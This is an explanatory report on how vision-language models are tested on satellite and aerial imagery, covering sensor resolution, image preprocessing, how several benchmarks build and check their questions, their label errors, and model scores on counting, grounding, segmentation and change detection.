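# Evaluating large vision-language models on Earth observation: what the benchmarks measure and where they mislead

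## What does it mean to ask a language model about a satellite image?

Earth observation (EO) means collecting and interpreting images and measurements of the Earth's surface from satellites, aircraft and drones. The imaging part is also called remote sensing. People use it to monitor deforestation, desertification, air pollution and farming, among other things (Koletsis, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026, *A High-Level Survey of Optical Remote Sensing*).

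Programs for analysing satellite images used to do one task each. Weng, Pang and Xia (2025), in *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing*, note that an older program that could caption an image could not answer a question about it. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can ask in plain words how many ships are in a harbour and then ask about the warehouses behind it. This report covers large VLMs built around a language model, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

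A benchmark is a fixed set of images and questions with reference answers, and a model's score summarises how well its answers match the references. In *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 120 public datasets that pair EO images with text, some for training and some for testing. They found that more new datasets appeared in 2025 than in all earlier years combined.

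### How overhead images differ from photographs

Unlike a photograph of a street, an overhead image has no right way up. A picture of an airport turned by ninety degrees is still a normal picture of an airport. Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mission Critical* that orientation carries useful information in ordinary photographs, and that common image software takes advantage of it. Overhead images lack this information. They also lack most of the side views by which people recognise things, so a building appears as a roof and a car as a small rectangle.

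How small an object appears in a satellite image depends on the ground sampling distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. The commercial satellite WorldView-3 records images at 0.3 m per pixel, while the MODIS instrument covers the whole Earth daily at 500 m. At 0.3 m, a car 4.5 m long spans 15 pixels. At 10 m, a common value for free satellite images, it spans less than half the width of one pixel, and no model can count cars in such an image. Enlarging the image adds pixels but no detail.

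Objects also range in size from under a metre (a small tree) to several kilometres (a forest), often in the same scene, and there can be many of them. Koletsis and colleagues report that the second version of DOTA, a collection of overhead images that many benchmarks reuse, has about 1.8 million labelled objects in 11,268 images, or roughly 160 per image.

Satellite images also differ in what the sensor records. An optical camera records reflected sunlight, and the simplest kind stores red, green and blue, as a phone does. A multispectral image has more wavelength bands, some invisible to the eye. The European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13, from violet light at 443 nanometres to infrared at about 2,200, according to NASA. Four of the bands have 10 m pixels, six have 20 m and three have 60 m. Analysts combine the bands to monitor vegetation, soil and water.

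Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), by contrast, sends out pulses of microwaves and records their echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite using 5 cm waves would need an antenna about 4,250 m long for 10 m resolution. That is impractical, so engineers simulate a long antenna, the "synthetic aperture", by combining many echoes from a short one as it moves along its orbit.

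In a radar image, calm water is black because it reflects the radar pulse away from the satellite, as NASA's *Get to Know SAR* explains. Buildings and bridges are bright spots, mountaintops appear to lean towards the sensor, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers the scene. Someone who reads the image as a black-and-white photograph will misread much of it, and a model trained mostly on photographs is prone to the same mistakes.

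### From pixels to an answer

Weng and colleagues describe three parts that most of these models share: a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers; a connector, which converts those lists into a form the language model can use; and the language model itself.

Before the model processes an image, software resizes it if it exceeds a size limit. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra (October 2026), the model handles images in patches of 32×32 pixels, and the "high" detail setting allows 2,500 patches. In the documentation's example, a 2048×2048 image would need 4,096 patches, so the software shrinks it to 1600×1600. If the original had a ground sampling distance of 0.3 m, the resized image has one of about 0.38 m, and a car 15 pixels long shrinks to about 12. The "original" setting, the default for this model, would have left the image unchanged. Two evaluations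 of the same model on the same benchmark can therefore give it images at different resolutions.

Other developers set different limits. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives a patch size of 28×28 pixels and a maximum of 4,784 patches for recent Claude models, while Google's *Media resolution* page recommends a setting for Gemini 3 and 4 that uses at most 1,120 tokens per image. A token is a unit of a language model's input or output, such as a word, part of a word or, here, part of an image. These counts can't be used to rank the models, because a token may cover a different area in each.

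Shrinking a large image loses small objects, and that loss is central to the tests on very large images later in this report. The alternative is to cut the image into tiles. EarthDial, a model built for EO images (Soni, Dudhane and colleagues, 2024), uses up to 40 tiles of 448×448 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole scene for context.

The image then goes to the encoder. GeoChat (Kuckreja, Danish and colleagues, 2023) is an old model but a clear example. Its encoder normally takes an image of 336×336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches of 14×14 pixels. Kuckreja and colleagues judged this too coarse for small objects, so they adapted the encoder to take 504×504 pixels, or 1,296 patches. The encoder describes each patch with 1,024 numbers, and the connector turns these into 4,096 numbers, as many as this language model uses to represent a word.

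The language model then receives the image tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token,

P(wⱼ | x, q, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁),

where x is the image, q the question and w₁ to wⱼ₋₁ the answer so far. Even a location comes out this way. GeoChat writes a box as four numbers between 0 and 100, for the left, top, right and bottom edges, plus an angle for objects that lie diagonally. When such a model answers "seven" to a counting question, "seven" was a likely continuation of the text. Nothing in the procedure obliges the model to find seven objects first, although a model with access to other software can call on a separate counting tool.

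OpenAI warns that its models give approximate counts, struggle to locate objects precisely and make errors on rotated images. Anthropic also warns about counting, especially when an image contains large numbers of small objects, as a satellite image of a car park does.

People usually discard a satellite image's bands beyond red, green and blue before giving it to a language model. Rolf and colleagues describe the common practice of removing all but three channels so that software for photographs will run. This is hard to avoid with the general models, because OpenAI and Anthropic accept only everyday picture formats such as JPEG and PNG, whereas satellite data normally come in specialised files with more channels and finer brightness steps. Radar images must also be converted to ordinary pictures first. EarthDial keeps the extra bands by passing them through its encoder three at a time and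 merging the results.

The same two companies' models do not read an image file's metadata either, so they lack the ground sampling distance, date, place and sensor unless the question includes them. If neither the image nor the question gives a scale, a model can estimate the length of a runway only from objects of familiar size.

### General and specialised models

A general model is a VLM for all kinds of images. A specialised model is one that researchers have trained further on remote sensing images, typically with many questions and answers about them.

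Kuckreja and colleagues built GeoChat from LLaVA-1.5, a general model, by training it on about 306,000 instructions they made from existing EO datasets. They adjusted only the language model and left the encoder and connector unchanged. Pang, Weng and colleagues (2024) retrained every part of their model, VHM, on 1.4 million overhead images. A Google model wrote the captions for those images, and in a manual check of 315 captions, about 82% of the content was accurate. They also added questions about objects that are not in the image, to teach the model to reject such questions. EarthDial used over 11 million question-answer pairs, and its last training stage covered multispectral and radar images.

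These models are small by recent standards. GeoChat and VHM use a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and EarthDial has 4 billion in total. General models have also been trained on satellite images, since the web collections used to train them contain plenty.

### The tasks

Most benchmarks draw on the same few tasks.

| Task | Sample question | Form of the answer | Usual score |
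|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | What is the scene type? | One label, such as "airport" | Accuracy |
| Visual question answering (VQA) | Is there a bridge over the river? | A word, a phrase or an option | Accuracy |
| Counting | How many aircraft stand beside the terminal? | A number | Accuracy or average error |
| Visual grounding | Where is the white ship closest to the pier? | A box | Intersection over union |
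| Segmentation | Which pixels belong to the flooded road? | A mask: the exact set of pixels | Intersection over union |
| Captioning | Describe the image in detail. | Free text | Similarity to a reference text, or a grade from another model |
| Change description | What has changed between these two images? | Free text | As for captioning |

The task categories overlap. Zhou and colleagues treat scene classification as visual question answering (VQA) in which the question never changes, and counting as VQA in which the answer is a whole number. But accuracy is a poor metric for counting, because if an image contains 50 cars, answers of 49 and 5 both score zero. Some benchmarks therefore report the average size of the error instead.

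### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% for yes/no questions, 25% with four options and 20% with five. A score of 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on yes/no questions, but halfway there with five options. Luck also affects scores more when a test has few questions. One part of VHM's test has 100 questions with five options each, and pure guessing there would usually score between about 12% and 28%.

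The averaging method can change a score just as much. That part of the test also has 300 questions about objects that are not in the image. A model that rejected every question would get those 300 right and the other 100 wrong, for an overall accuracy of 75%. Pang and colleagues compute the accuracy of each group separately and take the mean, which lowers this model's score to 50%.

Boxes and masks need a measure that allows for near misses. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose that on GeoChat's scale of 0 to 100 the true box around a ship runs from 20 to 60 across and from 30 to 60 down, and the model's box from 30 to 70 across and from 40 to 70 down:

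- Each box has an area of 40 × 30 = 1,200.
- They share the region from 30 to 60 across and 40 to 60 down, which is 30 × 20 = 600.
- Together they cover 1,200 + 1,200 − 600 = 1,800.
- IoU = 600 / 1,800 ≈ 0.33.

Benchmarks commonly count a box as correct when its IoU is above 0.5, which Zhou and colleagues call the standard threshold, so the model's box counts as wrong. If it had been off by 5 in each direction instead of 10, its IoU would have been 0.57 and it would have counted as correct.

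With small objects, a slight position error can put a box below the threshold. The 4.5 m car, for example, is 15 pixels long and 6 wide at 0.3 m per pixel. A box of the right size placed 3 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 0.33, so the model scores nothing despite locating the car to within a metre. A low grounding score can therefore come from a model that finds objects but places them slightly wrong. Identifying such a model requires the IoU values themselves or a lower threshold.

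High scores can also mislead, usually because of the questions. A high score is evidence of an ability only if the model needed that ability to get it. If a four-option question asks what is parked at the gates of an airport terminal, anyone can answer "aircraft" without seeing the image. If a test asks whether there are buildings in the scene and the right answer is "yes" nine times in ten, a model that always says yes gets 90%. Zhou and colleagues complain that inflated scores in this field often bear little relation to how well a model generalises, and they attribute much of the problem to test images that were already in the training data.

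## How is a benchmark for satellite and aerial images built?

Each benchmark item needs an image, a question and a correct answer. Multiple-choice items also need wrong options, called distractors. People can write the text by hand, but this is slow. Among the caption collections that Zhou and colleagues list, the hand-written NWPU-Captions (2022) has 157,500 captions, while Git-10M (2025), partly written by software, has 10.5 million. Builders who want many questions therefore take the answers from existing sources, such as maps or the labels of older datasets, and use software to write much of the text.

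### Questions from map data

Lobry, Marcos and colleagues (2020), in *RSVQA*, took their answers from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers draw and label. They made two datasets. The low-resolution one has 772 Sentinel-2 images of the Netherlands, each 2.56 km across with 10 m pixels. The high-resolution one has 10,659 aerial photographs from the north-eastern United States, each 77 m across with 15 cm pixels. There are about 100 questions per image, or more than 1.1 million in total, and software wrote all of them:

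1. It picks a kind of object at random: a road, a water area, a type of building or a type of land use.
2. It may add a shape or a size. In the aerial photographs, a "small" object covers less than 100 m² and a "large" one at least 500 m².
3. It may add a position, such as "left of a water area".
4. It picks a question type (count, presence, area, comparison, or rural versus urban) and fills in a template such as "How many ___ are there?"
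5. It looks up every matching object that the map shows within the image's borders. Their number answers a counting question, and a presence question gets "yes" if the number is above zero.

If the map has four buildings under 100 m² in the area the photograph covers, the answer to "How many small buildings are there?" can be set to 4 without anyone having to look at the photograph.

This is also the method's weakness, because the answers describe the map rather than the image. Lobry and colleagues found that some objects were missing from the map or slightly misplaced. They also could not match the map's date to the images, since a new entry may be a new building or an old one that a volunteer has only just drawn. The aerial photographs date from 2000 to 2016, so an answer can include a warehouse built after the photograph was taken. One such error can make the answers to dozens of questions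 wrong, because all the questions about an image rely on the same part of the map.

Fixed rules also give ordinary words odd meanings. Two objects are "next to" each other if they are less than 1,000 m apart, so any two objects in a photograph 77 m wide qualify. "Urban" means that the number of buildings exceeds a threshold. In one test image, the map shows three buildings that touch, and a viewer could reasonably see them as one.

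Some answers can't be seen in an image at 10 m per pixel. The largest count in the low-resolution set was 17,139 objects in an image of 65,536 pixels, which leaves fewer than four pixels for each object. Lobry and colleagues replaced exact counts in this set with five ranges, from "0" to "more than 1000". The ranges make the answers more reasonable, but they don't help when a question is about a pond or a type of building that isn't visible in the image.

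*BigEarthNet.txt* (Herzog, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to land cover. It started from 464,044 pairs of radar and multispectral images from ten European countries, each with a map that assigns every pixel to a class such as arable land or coniferous forest. Software extracts from each map which classes are present, how many separate regions each one forms, how large they are and which ones touch. It then puts these facts into template sentences, along with the country, season and climate zone.

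The template captions match the map but are monotonous, so Herzog and colleagues had a language model, Llama 4 Scout, reword them. In a second pass, the model compared its text with the original sentences, removed any information it had added and restored any it had dropped. The questions come straight from templates, with more than 20 wordings for each type. The full dataset has 9.6 million texts, about half of them for training.

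### New images

*CHOICE* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids public datasets because models may have trained on them. The researchers collected their own images, mostly from Google Earth Engine (an online archive of satellite imagery) and mostly in 50 cities drawn at random from a list of 1,000. The benchmark has 10,507 questions in 23 tasks; 9,407 are multiple choice, and the rest require a box or a mask.

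To find pictures of airports, for example, An and colleagues looked up places that OpenStreetMap tags as aerodromes and downloaded images of them. In *RSVQA*, the map entry alone would have determined the answer. For this benchmark, two image classifiers also had to agree on the category with more than 99% confidence, and people then reviewed the results. These checks should remove most map errors, but they also remove any image that either classifier couldn't categorize with that confidence. The 2,000 remaining images are therefore probably easier than a random sample of airports, beaches and car parks. All 24 models that An and colleagues tested, none newer than 2024, scored between 87% and 97% on this task.

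For questions about individual objects, two detection programs searched images from 30 of the cities and drew a box around each object they found. Annotators checked that the boxes were accurate and complete, and kept those that both programs were confident about. The number of boxes is the answer to a counting question, and their centres give the answer to a location question. A program that groups similar pixels determines the colour of a vehicle.

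No program could describe scenes or changes well enough, so people wrote those descriptions, and GPT-4 wrote the distractors. There were also too few images of disasters, so An and colleagues used an image generator to make 50 each of earthquakes, fires, floods and landslides. A model that does well on these generated images may not do as well on real ones.

The benchmark as a whole covers 50 cities, but the scene images come from 10, the pairs of images that show changes from six, and the seasonal images from four. All the building height data come from China.

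### Old labels with new wording

*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 39 public datasets with new images, some of which come from Jilin-1, a Chinese satellite constellation, and had never been public before. It has 28 tasks, 9,275 images (9,295 in the paper's conclusion) and 44,210 "instructions". Fu and colleagues usually worded each question in five ways, to test whether a model gives the same answer every time, and counted each wording as an instruction, so the number of distinct questions is probably nearer 9,000 than 44,000.

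They also had to turn raw radar data into pictures. For images from the company Capella Space, they kept only the strength of the echoes, put it on a logarithmic scale, cut off both extremes and spread the rest over 256 shades of grey. A different scale or cut-off would have given the models a different picture of the same place.

For tasks with reliable public labels, Fu and colleagues kept the label as the answer and had GPT-4o write the question and the distractors. Suppose they start with an overhead image from SODA, a public collection of labelled small objects and one of their sources for counting. A counting question would take shape like this:

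1. The dataset comes with a list of boxes, one for each object, with a class name beside each. Twelve of them are "airplane", so the answer is 12.
2. A person looks at the image and discards it if it is ambiguous, for instance if the edge cuts an aeroplane in half.
3. GPT-4o drafts the question and three wrong numbers. Fu and colleagues say that distractors should be more than 30% away from the correct value, though not whether this applies to every task. Here it would rule out everything from 9 to 15, so GPT-4o might offer 7, 16 and 20.
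4. GPT-4o or a person rewords the question four times.
5. Two checkers compare the wordings and the answer with the image, and both must approve.

The finished question asks how many aeroplanes there are and offers 7, 12, 16 and 20.

Each step can introduce an error. The people who drew the boxes may have missed an aeroplane in shadow. One of the reworded questions may say "aircraft" instead of "aeroplane", and if two helicopters are parked nearby, its correct answer is 14, which is not among the options.

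The wide gaps between the options make some of these label errors harmless. If there are actually 13 aeroplanes but the label says 12, a model that counts correctly will still choose 12 because it is the closest option. But a model that only estimates will also choose 12 if its estimate is anywhere from 10 to 13. Asking for a number instead of offering four options would test counting better, but the same label error would then cause a correct count to be marked wrong.

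Fu and colleagues describe the source of the counts in two different ways. In the main text, they say they used the original annotations because language models are poor at precise numbers. In the appendix, they say GPT-4o produced the initial counts and people corrected them. The difference matters because a person correcting proposed counts can easily check a count of 12 but may be tempted to accept a count of 300.

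GPT-4o also drafted the reference texts for captions and for changes between two images, and people then verified them. The score measures similarity to the reference, so this could favour GPT-4o, which scored best of all models on both tasks. But it scored worse than most models on long-term trends, where it also helped with the references, so the advantage may be small.

### Wrong options

Weak distractors let a model find the answer by elimination. In an example question from *CHOICE*, the model must choose which of four animals is most likely to appear in the scene: a seahorse, a bear, a whale or a dolphin. Three of them live in the sea and would all be defensible if the image showed the sea, so the answer has to be the bear.

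GPT-4's distractors can have the same problem. An and colleagues told GPT-4 to swap objects, positions, colours and settings while keeping the description plausible. In one question about changes, the correct option is a new car park with large vehicles. One wrong option is a playground full of brightly coloured bicycles. At 0.3 m per pixel, a bicycle is about six pixels long and two wide, which is too small for anyone to describe its colour with confidence. A model can use this to rule the option out.

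In another printed example, the question reveals the answer by calling the picture an airport scene when only one of the four captions mentions an airport. Such questions can't be common in the benchmark itself, because models that weren't given the image scored close to chance on the caption task.

Answer options can also be too similar. For scene classification, An and colleagues took distractors from the labels of other images, and one example offers both "medium residential" and "dense residential". They list a single set of OpenStreetMap tags for dense, medium and sparse housing, so the tags don't distinguish between them. That was left to classifiers and reviewers, and a model that uses different boundaries is marked wrong.

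Herzog and colleagues chose their distractors by rule. When the correct answer to a yes/no question about number or size is "no", the class in question is present and only the stated figure is wrong, so a model can't get the answer just by noticing that the class is missing. For presence questions, the false class is a close relative of a true one, such as mixed forest in place of coniferous forest. These distractors are much harder to eliminate than an implausible one such as a seahorse, but they are also harder for people to check. Herzog and colleagues say that telling those two forest types apart requires wavelengths outside the visible range.

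### Answers nobody can check

A person cannot verify some reference answers from the image. In one *CHOICE* question, the model must estimate how many people live in an area, and the options are 146,944, 163,315, 114,165 and 2,616. The images for this task have 10 m pixels and are about 5 km across. A person looking at a dense city could reject the last number but could not choose between the first two, which differ by 11%. The reference answer is itself an estimate, taken from the WorldPop dataset. Other questions are about carbon dioxide emissions, with answers from a similar dataset.

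The November 2024 version of GPT-4o chose "can't judge" for 70.2% of the questions in the population group. That is often the sensible answer, but it did not help the model's score, which was 28% on the population and emissions questions combined, compared with 47% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The building heights have similar problems. The labels started as estimates from a height map of China, and volunteers corrected any that disagreed with their own estimates from the images. This may not have improved the labels, because heights are very hard to judge from above. In one example the options are 17, 87, 95 and 105 m, so the volunteers would have to tell an 87 m tower from a 95 m one. Another 200 questions are about whether a vehicle in a single still image is moving, so a car waiting at a traffic light could easily get the wrong label.

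For questions about seasons, the reference answer depends on the date of the image. This works in Qingdao, where winters are cold. But Bangkok, another of the four cities, is hot all year, so a model shown four images of it may have no visible evidence of which one was taken in winter, even though the archive records the dates.

Large counts are a milder case. If a car park holds 300 cars, each 15 pixels long and 6 wide, two careful people will seldom get the same count. A checker can tell that 30 is wrong but can't confirm 300 over 290 without marking every car. This hardly matters when the answer options are far apart, but if the test requires the exact number, the reference answer may be no better than the model's.

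### Who checks the questions?

The four projects differ widely in how much people checked.

| Benchmark | Who checked | What they checked | Rule for acceptance | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RSVQA* | No check described | None of the finished questions | None | None |
| *CHOICE* | Six of 12 annotators from the authors' research group | Every question | All three members of a team approve | None |
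| *OmniEarth* | Three groups of two professionals | Every instruction | Both members of a group approve | None |
| *BigEarthNet.txt* | Not specified | 3,209 random captions, about 0.7% of the total | Four yes/no criteria | 22.5% failed at least one |

*CHOICE* has the most clearly documented procedure. Six annotators collected the images and wrote the questions, and the other six checked them in two teams of three. A question went back if any checker objected. If each checker independently overlooks one error in five, all three on a team overlook the same error 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Such checking works well for mistakes that are visible in the image, such as a wrong count of roundabouts or a question with two correct options.

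Three checkers are no better than one at catching a wrong population figure, because each will overlook it almost every time. The checkers also came from the same research group as the question writers, so they may share assumptions about where the "medium residential" category ends that an outsider might have challenged.

Fu and colleagues put each group through three rounds of checks. They found almost no variation in the responses between rounds and concluded that the five wordings of each question mean the same. But consistent responses can still be wrong. Checkers who always read "aircraft" as "aeroplane" will agree with each other and miss the helicopters. Even at 30 seconds per instruction, which is too short to verify a large count, one person would need about 370 hours to check all 44,210 once.

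They also report a rejection rate above 60% in connection with repeated rounds of prompting. They don't define the rate, but it probably means that they threw out most of the drafts. That would show that the drafts were poor and the checkers strict, but not how many errors remained. The documentation contains at least one error. The appendix describes 200 images from MAR20, a dataset of military aircraft images, as radar images, but the paper's table of sources lists MAR20 as optical.

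A more revealing check would be to have people answer the finished questions without seeing the reference answers. This would identify questions that experts can't answer, or where they agree with each other but not with the reference. Neither An and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report a human score of this kind.

Only Herzog and colleagues measured how often their texts were wrong. After Llama reworded the captions, they checked a random sample of 3,209 for correct language, factual accuracy, completeness and leftover fragments from the model. On average, 93.76% of captions met each criterion, but only 77.5% met all four. The margin of error for that figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so roughly 100,000 captions in the whole dataset probably have at least one fault.

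Overall, 22.5% of captions failed at least one of the four criteria. The failure rates for the individual criteria add up to about 25%, so most of the faulty captions had only one fault. Some were only clumsily worded, so the rate of factual errors is lower than 22.5%. But 22.5% is still high for captions that started as correct template sentences and that the model had already compared with those sentences once.

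Herzog and colleagues therefore built a separate test set from 1,082 image pairs whose captions had passed all four criteria. It has 15,029 texts, of which 970 are captions. The other 14,059 are questions and location tasks that come from the templates and the land-cover map. The researchers call the whole set manually verified, but they describe checking only the captions. If the map has the wrong kind of forest, the caption and the questions will all repeat the mistake, and a checker who compares the caption with the map won't notice it.

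## Which abilities do the tests cover, and how well do models do?

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Good at captioning, bad at counting*, tested GPT-4V, an early general-purpose model that accepts images, on EO tasks. In their benchmark, VLEO-Bench, a model must name landmarks, caption images, classify land, draw boxes around objects, count trees, cars, buildings and animals, and assess disaster damage from before-and-after images.

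GPT-4V picked the right name out of five for 67% of 602 landmarks in the United States. Zhang and Wang judged its captions to be more detailed than the dataset's human-written ones. It did much worse at locating and counting objects. Only 7.6% of its boxes had an IoU (overlap with the correct box) above 0.5. Its counts followed the true numbers fairly well for cars (R² of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement) and buildings (0.68), but poorly for trees (0.20), destroyed buildings (0.10) and animals (0.08). Zhang and Wang concluded that the model was unusable for disaster relief that involves counting.

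*GEOBench-VLM* (Danish, Munir and colleagues, 2024) extended the range to 31 tasks, some of which require pixel outlines or use radar images or longer series of images. Most of the questions are multiple choice with five options. The best of the 13 models tested, LLaVA-OneVision, answered 41.7% correctly, about twice the 20% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o scored slightly lower.

Newer models do better on the same questions. *More with Less* (Ailuro, Markov and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.3% for its specialised model, MLRS, up from 39.4% for the general model it was built on. *EO-Jev* (Abouelhadid, Abuhani and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.8% for a specialised model that only chooses among given options, and 50.4% for the general model Qwen3.5-9B. *EO-Jev* leaves out the radar images, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. All these models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters,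 and the largest general models of 2026 would probably score higher.

*OmniEarth* gives the most detailed breakdown by task. The table lists the best score among the 19 models tested for 15 of the benchmark's 28 tasks. Unlike the other models listed, GeoRSCLIP can't write an answer and only picks the text that best matches the image. None of the tested models is newer than 2025, so the table is a better guide to which tasks are hard than to how well current models do them.

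| What the model must do | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a prominent place | 96.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Name the land cover | 89.3% | GPT-4o |
| Say how objects are positioned relative to each other | 88.6% | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| Recognise a major city | 78.6% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Name the type of scene | 72.6% | GeoRSCLIP |
| Draw a box around a single prominent object | 69.8% | InternVL3.5-38B |
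| Identify the exact type of an object, such as an aircraft model | 63.4% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Draw a box around the right object among several | 63.0% | GLM-4.6V |
| Identify the climate zone or approximate location | 62.7% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Count objects | 60.5% | InternVL3.5-8B |
| Choose a feasible route or plan | 45.6% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Tell the seasons apart | 41.1% | Qwen3-VL-32B |
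| Assess disaster damage | 40.6% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Estimate a length, area or distance | 37.0% | InternVL3-8B |
| Outline a described object | 23.0% (mean IoU) | EarthDial |

### Whole scenes

In a scene question, a model must identify the kind of place or surface an image shows. It can do this from the overall texture and layout without finding any particular object, which is probably why even early models did well.

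Classification scores depend heavily on the list of categories. GPT-4V had an average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, of 0.71 on one land use dataset but only 0.19 on another, fMoW, which has 62 kinds of facility. Zhang and Wang attribute the low score largely to ambiguous labels. Abouelhadid and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B still got only 26% right on fMoW, compared with 70% on NWPU-RESISC45, which has 45 scene types. The best specialised model reached 97% on NWPU-RESISC45.

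The usual scores for captioning, which seems a more demanding test of the same ability, compare the caption with a reference text rather than with the image. In GEOBench-VLM, Sphinx had the best caption score, 0.645, but answered only 22% of the multiple-choice questions about scenes correctly, which is close to chance. EarthDial answered 77% correctly but had one of the lowest caption scores, 0.538. A high caption score in this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model recognised what it was describing.

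### Counting

To count objects properly, a model has to recognise each one, separate it from its neighbours and avoid counting it twice. A multiple-choice question can be answered with a rough estimate. Danish and colleagues set their wrong options 20% and 40% away from the true count, so any estimate within about 10% leads to the right answer. Even so, the best model in 2024 chose correctly only 44% of the time.

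Small models still often miscount objects. On DOTA-v2, the collection with about 160 labelled objects per image, Qwen3.5-9B chose the right count 36% of the time. The specialised EO-Jev reached 48% after training on other images from the same collection. On a second dataset, NWPU VHR-10, Qwen3.5-9B reached 63% and EO-Jev 72%.

For the largest current models, the best evidence comes from images of disasters. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol eight counting questions, such as how many buildings were destroyed and how many road segments were blocked. They compared the answers with those of SIREN, their own system, which works in three steps:

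1. It finds each building and road in the image taken before the disaster.
2. Trained classifiers compare the two images and label each building or road, for example as damaged, blocked or residential.
3. Ordinary code selects the ones that meet the conditions in the question and counts them.

SIREN had the smallest average error on all eight questions. For destroyed homes, its error averaged 0.366 per pair of images, compared with 0.493 for Claude. Claude had no training specifically for that question, but it still beat four satellite image models that Gupta and colleagues had trained for it.

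The average error of only half a building may largely reflect how many of the image pairs contain few or no destroyed homes. A system that always answered zero would be exactly right on every pair with no destroyed homes. Gupta and colleagues sensibly use such a system as their reference point when they combine the results of the eight questions.

People also find large counts difficult. *XLSAR-Bench* (2026), a test on very large radar images, includes a human evaluation on seven tasks. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 100% and was lowest on counting.

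GEOBench-VLM has separate tasks for counting vehicles, aircraft, buildings, trees and several other things. Fu and colleagues object that counting vehicles and counting aircraft take essentially the same ability, and they are largely right. Scores for different objects can be far apart, as GPT-4V's results for cars and animals show, but the gap probably has more to do with how visible the objects are than with differences in the ability required. The animal images were tilted photographs from handheld cameras, and the trees were small and cluttered. Separate scores are still useful to someone who needs to count a particular kind of object, such as trees.

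### Locating objects

Scores have risen most on drawing boxes. GPT-4V scored 7.6% on a dataset called DIOR-RSVG, while *Earth-OneVision* (2026) reports 94.4% at the same threshold for a specialised model with only 2 billion parameters. That model scored 65.1% on another grounding dataset, RSVG, so its high score doesn't carry over to every kind of image.

General models vary widely in how well they locate objects. *WildRoadBench* (2026) tests whether models can draw boxes around road damage in aerial images, with 1,394 damaged spots to find. Gemini 3 Pro matched 689 of them and GPT-5.4 matched 358. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 49 and drew 2,702 boxes that matched nothing. In XLSAR-Bench, even GPT-6.1 Sol had a mean IoU of about 11% when locating objects in radar images, and the best open-weight model had 0.24%.

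To draw a correct box, a model must find objects of the right kind, such as ships, and pick the one that the phrase describes, such as the white ship closest to the pier. Fu and colleagues test these abilities separately, and some models get very different scores on the two. InternVL3.5-38B scored 69.8% when the image had one prominent object but 13.8% when the model had to choose among several. GLM-4.6V scored about 60% on both.

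General models find questions about relative position much easier than drawing boxes around objects. In *OmniEarth*, GPT-4o answered 75% of these questions correctly, but only 3.6% of its boxes were right when there were several objects. A model needs only a rough idea of the layout to say that a car park is north of a stadium, and the answer options narrow the choice further. *RICapBench* (2026), which scores both abilities on 1,930 images, found that models that locate objects well don't necessarily describe their relations well. "Spatial reasoning" can refer to either ability, so scores under that name should be reported with the question the model was asked.

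### Pixel outlines

A segmentation mask shows more clearly than a box whether a model can locate an object's edges. A box around a winding river or a flooded road would contain mostly other things.

Most models in *OmniEarth* had a mean IoU below 15% on all three segmentation tasks, and several scored zero. But language models output text, which is an awkward way to specify a mask with thousands of pixels. A model can instead list the corners of a polygon or pass the job to another program. MLRS does the latter by sending a short phrase and one or more boxes to SAM3, a separate segmentation model, which draws the mask.

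With this arrangement, Ailuro and colleagues raised mean IoU from 41% to 70% on one benchmark held out of training, but mean IoU reached only 16% on GEOBench-VLM. SAM3 also did considerably better on GEOBench-VLM when they left it unchanged than when they trained it with the language model. A segmentation score for such a system measures the language model and the segmentation model together, so it can change even if the language model's abilities stay the same.

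*OVEarth-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of what the language model contributes. Some of its queries name a category, while others describe an object by its position or function. Systems built on a language model took all of the top ten places on the descriptive queries and nine of the top ten on the category queries, so their advantage isn't limited to complicated descriptions.

### Measurement

Measurement questions ask for a building's area, a road's length or the distance between two objects. The model must find the edges and then convert pixels to metres. If no scale is given, a wrong answer may only reflect a wrong estimate of the scale. A correct answer may be based on the typical size of that kind of building instead of a measurement of the image.

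The best score for measuring size in *OmniEarth* was 37%, even though the wrong options are supposed to differ from the true value by at least 30%. More than half of the 19 models did no better than random guessing among six options, the most that Fu and colleagues normally offer. InternVL3-8B beat both its larger successor and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 13%. With scores this low and an order this odd, the ranking is weak evidence of which model measures best. Models may be favouring certain wrong sizes or failing to give a usable answer.

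One task in GEOBench-VLM is to estimate an earthquake's magnitude from radar images. Magnitude describes the earthquake at its source, but the images show only its effects at the surface, which also depend on its depth and the ground above it. GPT-4o got 8% right, less than half the chance level. It isn't clear that an expert would do well with the same images.

### Change over time

The simplest question about change is whether anything has changed. Harder ones ask what changed, how badly a building was damaged, or how an area developed over many years. A model can sometimes answer correctly by naming the most common change, so a right answer doesn't always show that it compared the images.

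Abouelhadid and colleagues asked d3-flash, the general model that they later trained to make EO-Jev, 468 questions about which type of land had changed most. It answered "buildings" 401 times, whatever the images showed. *GeoChrono* (2026) describes a related tendency in questions with several correct options. In its printed examples, Gemini 3 Flash and four other models selected changes that had not happened along with those that had.

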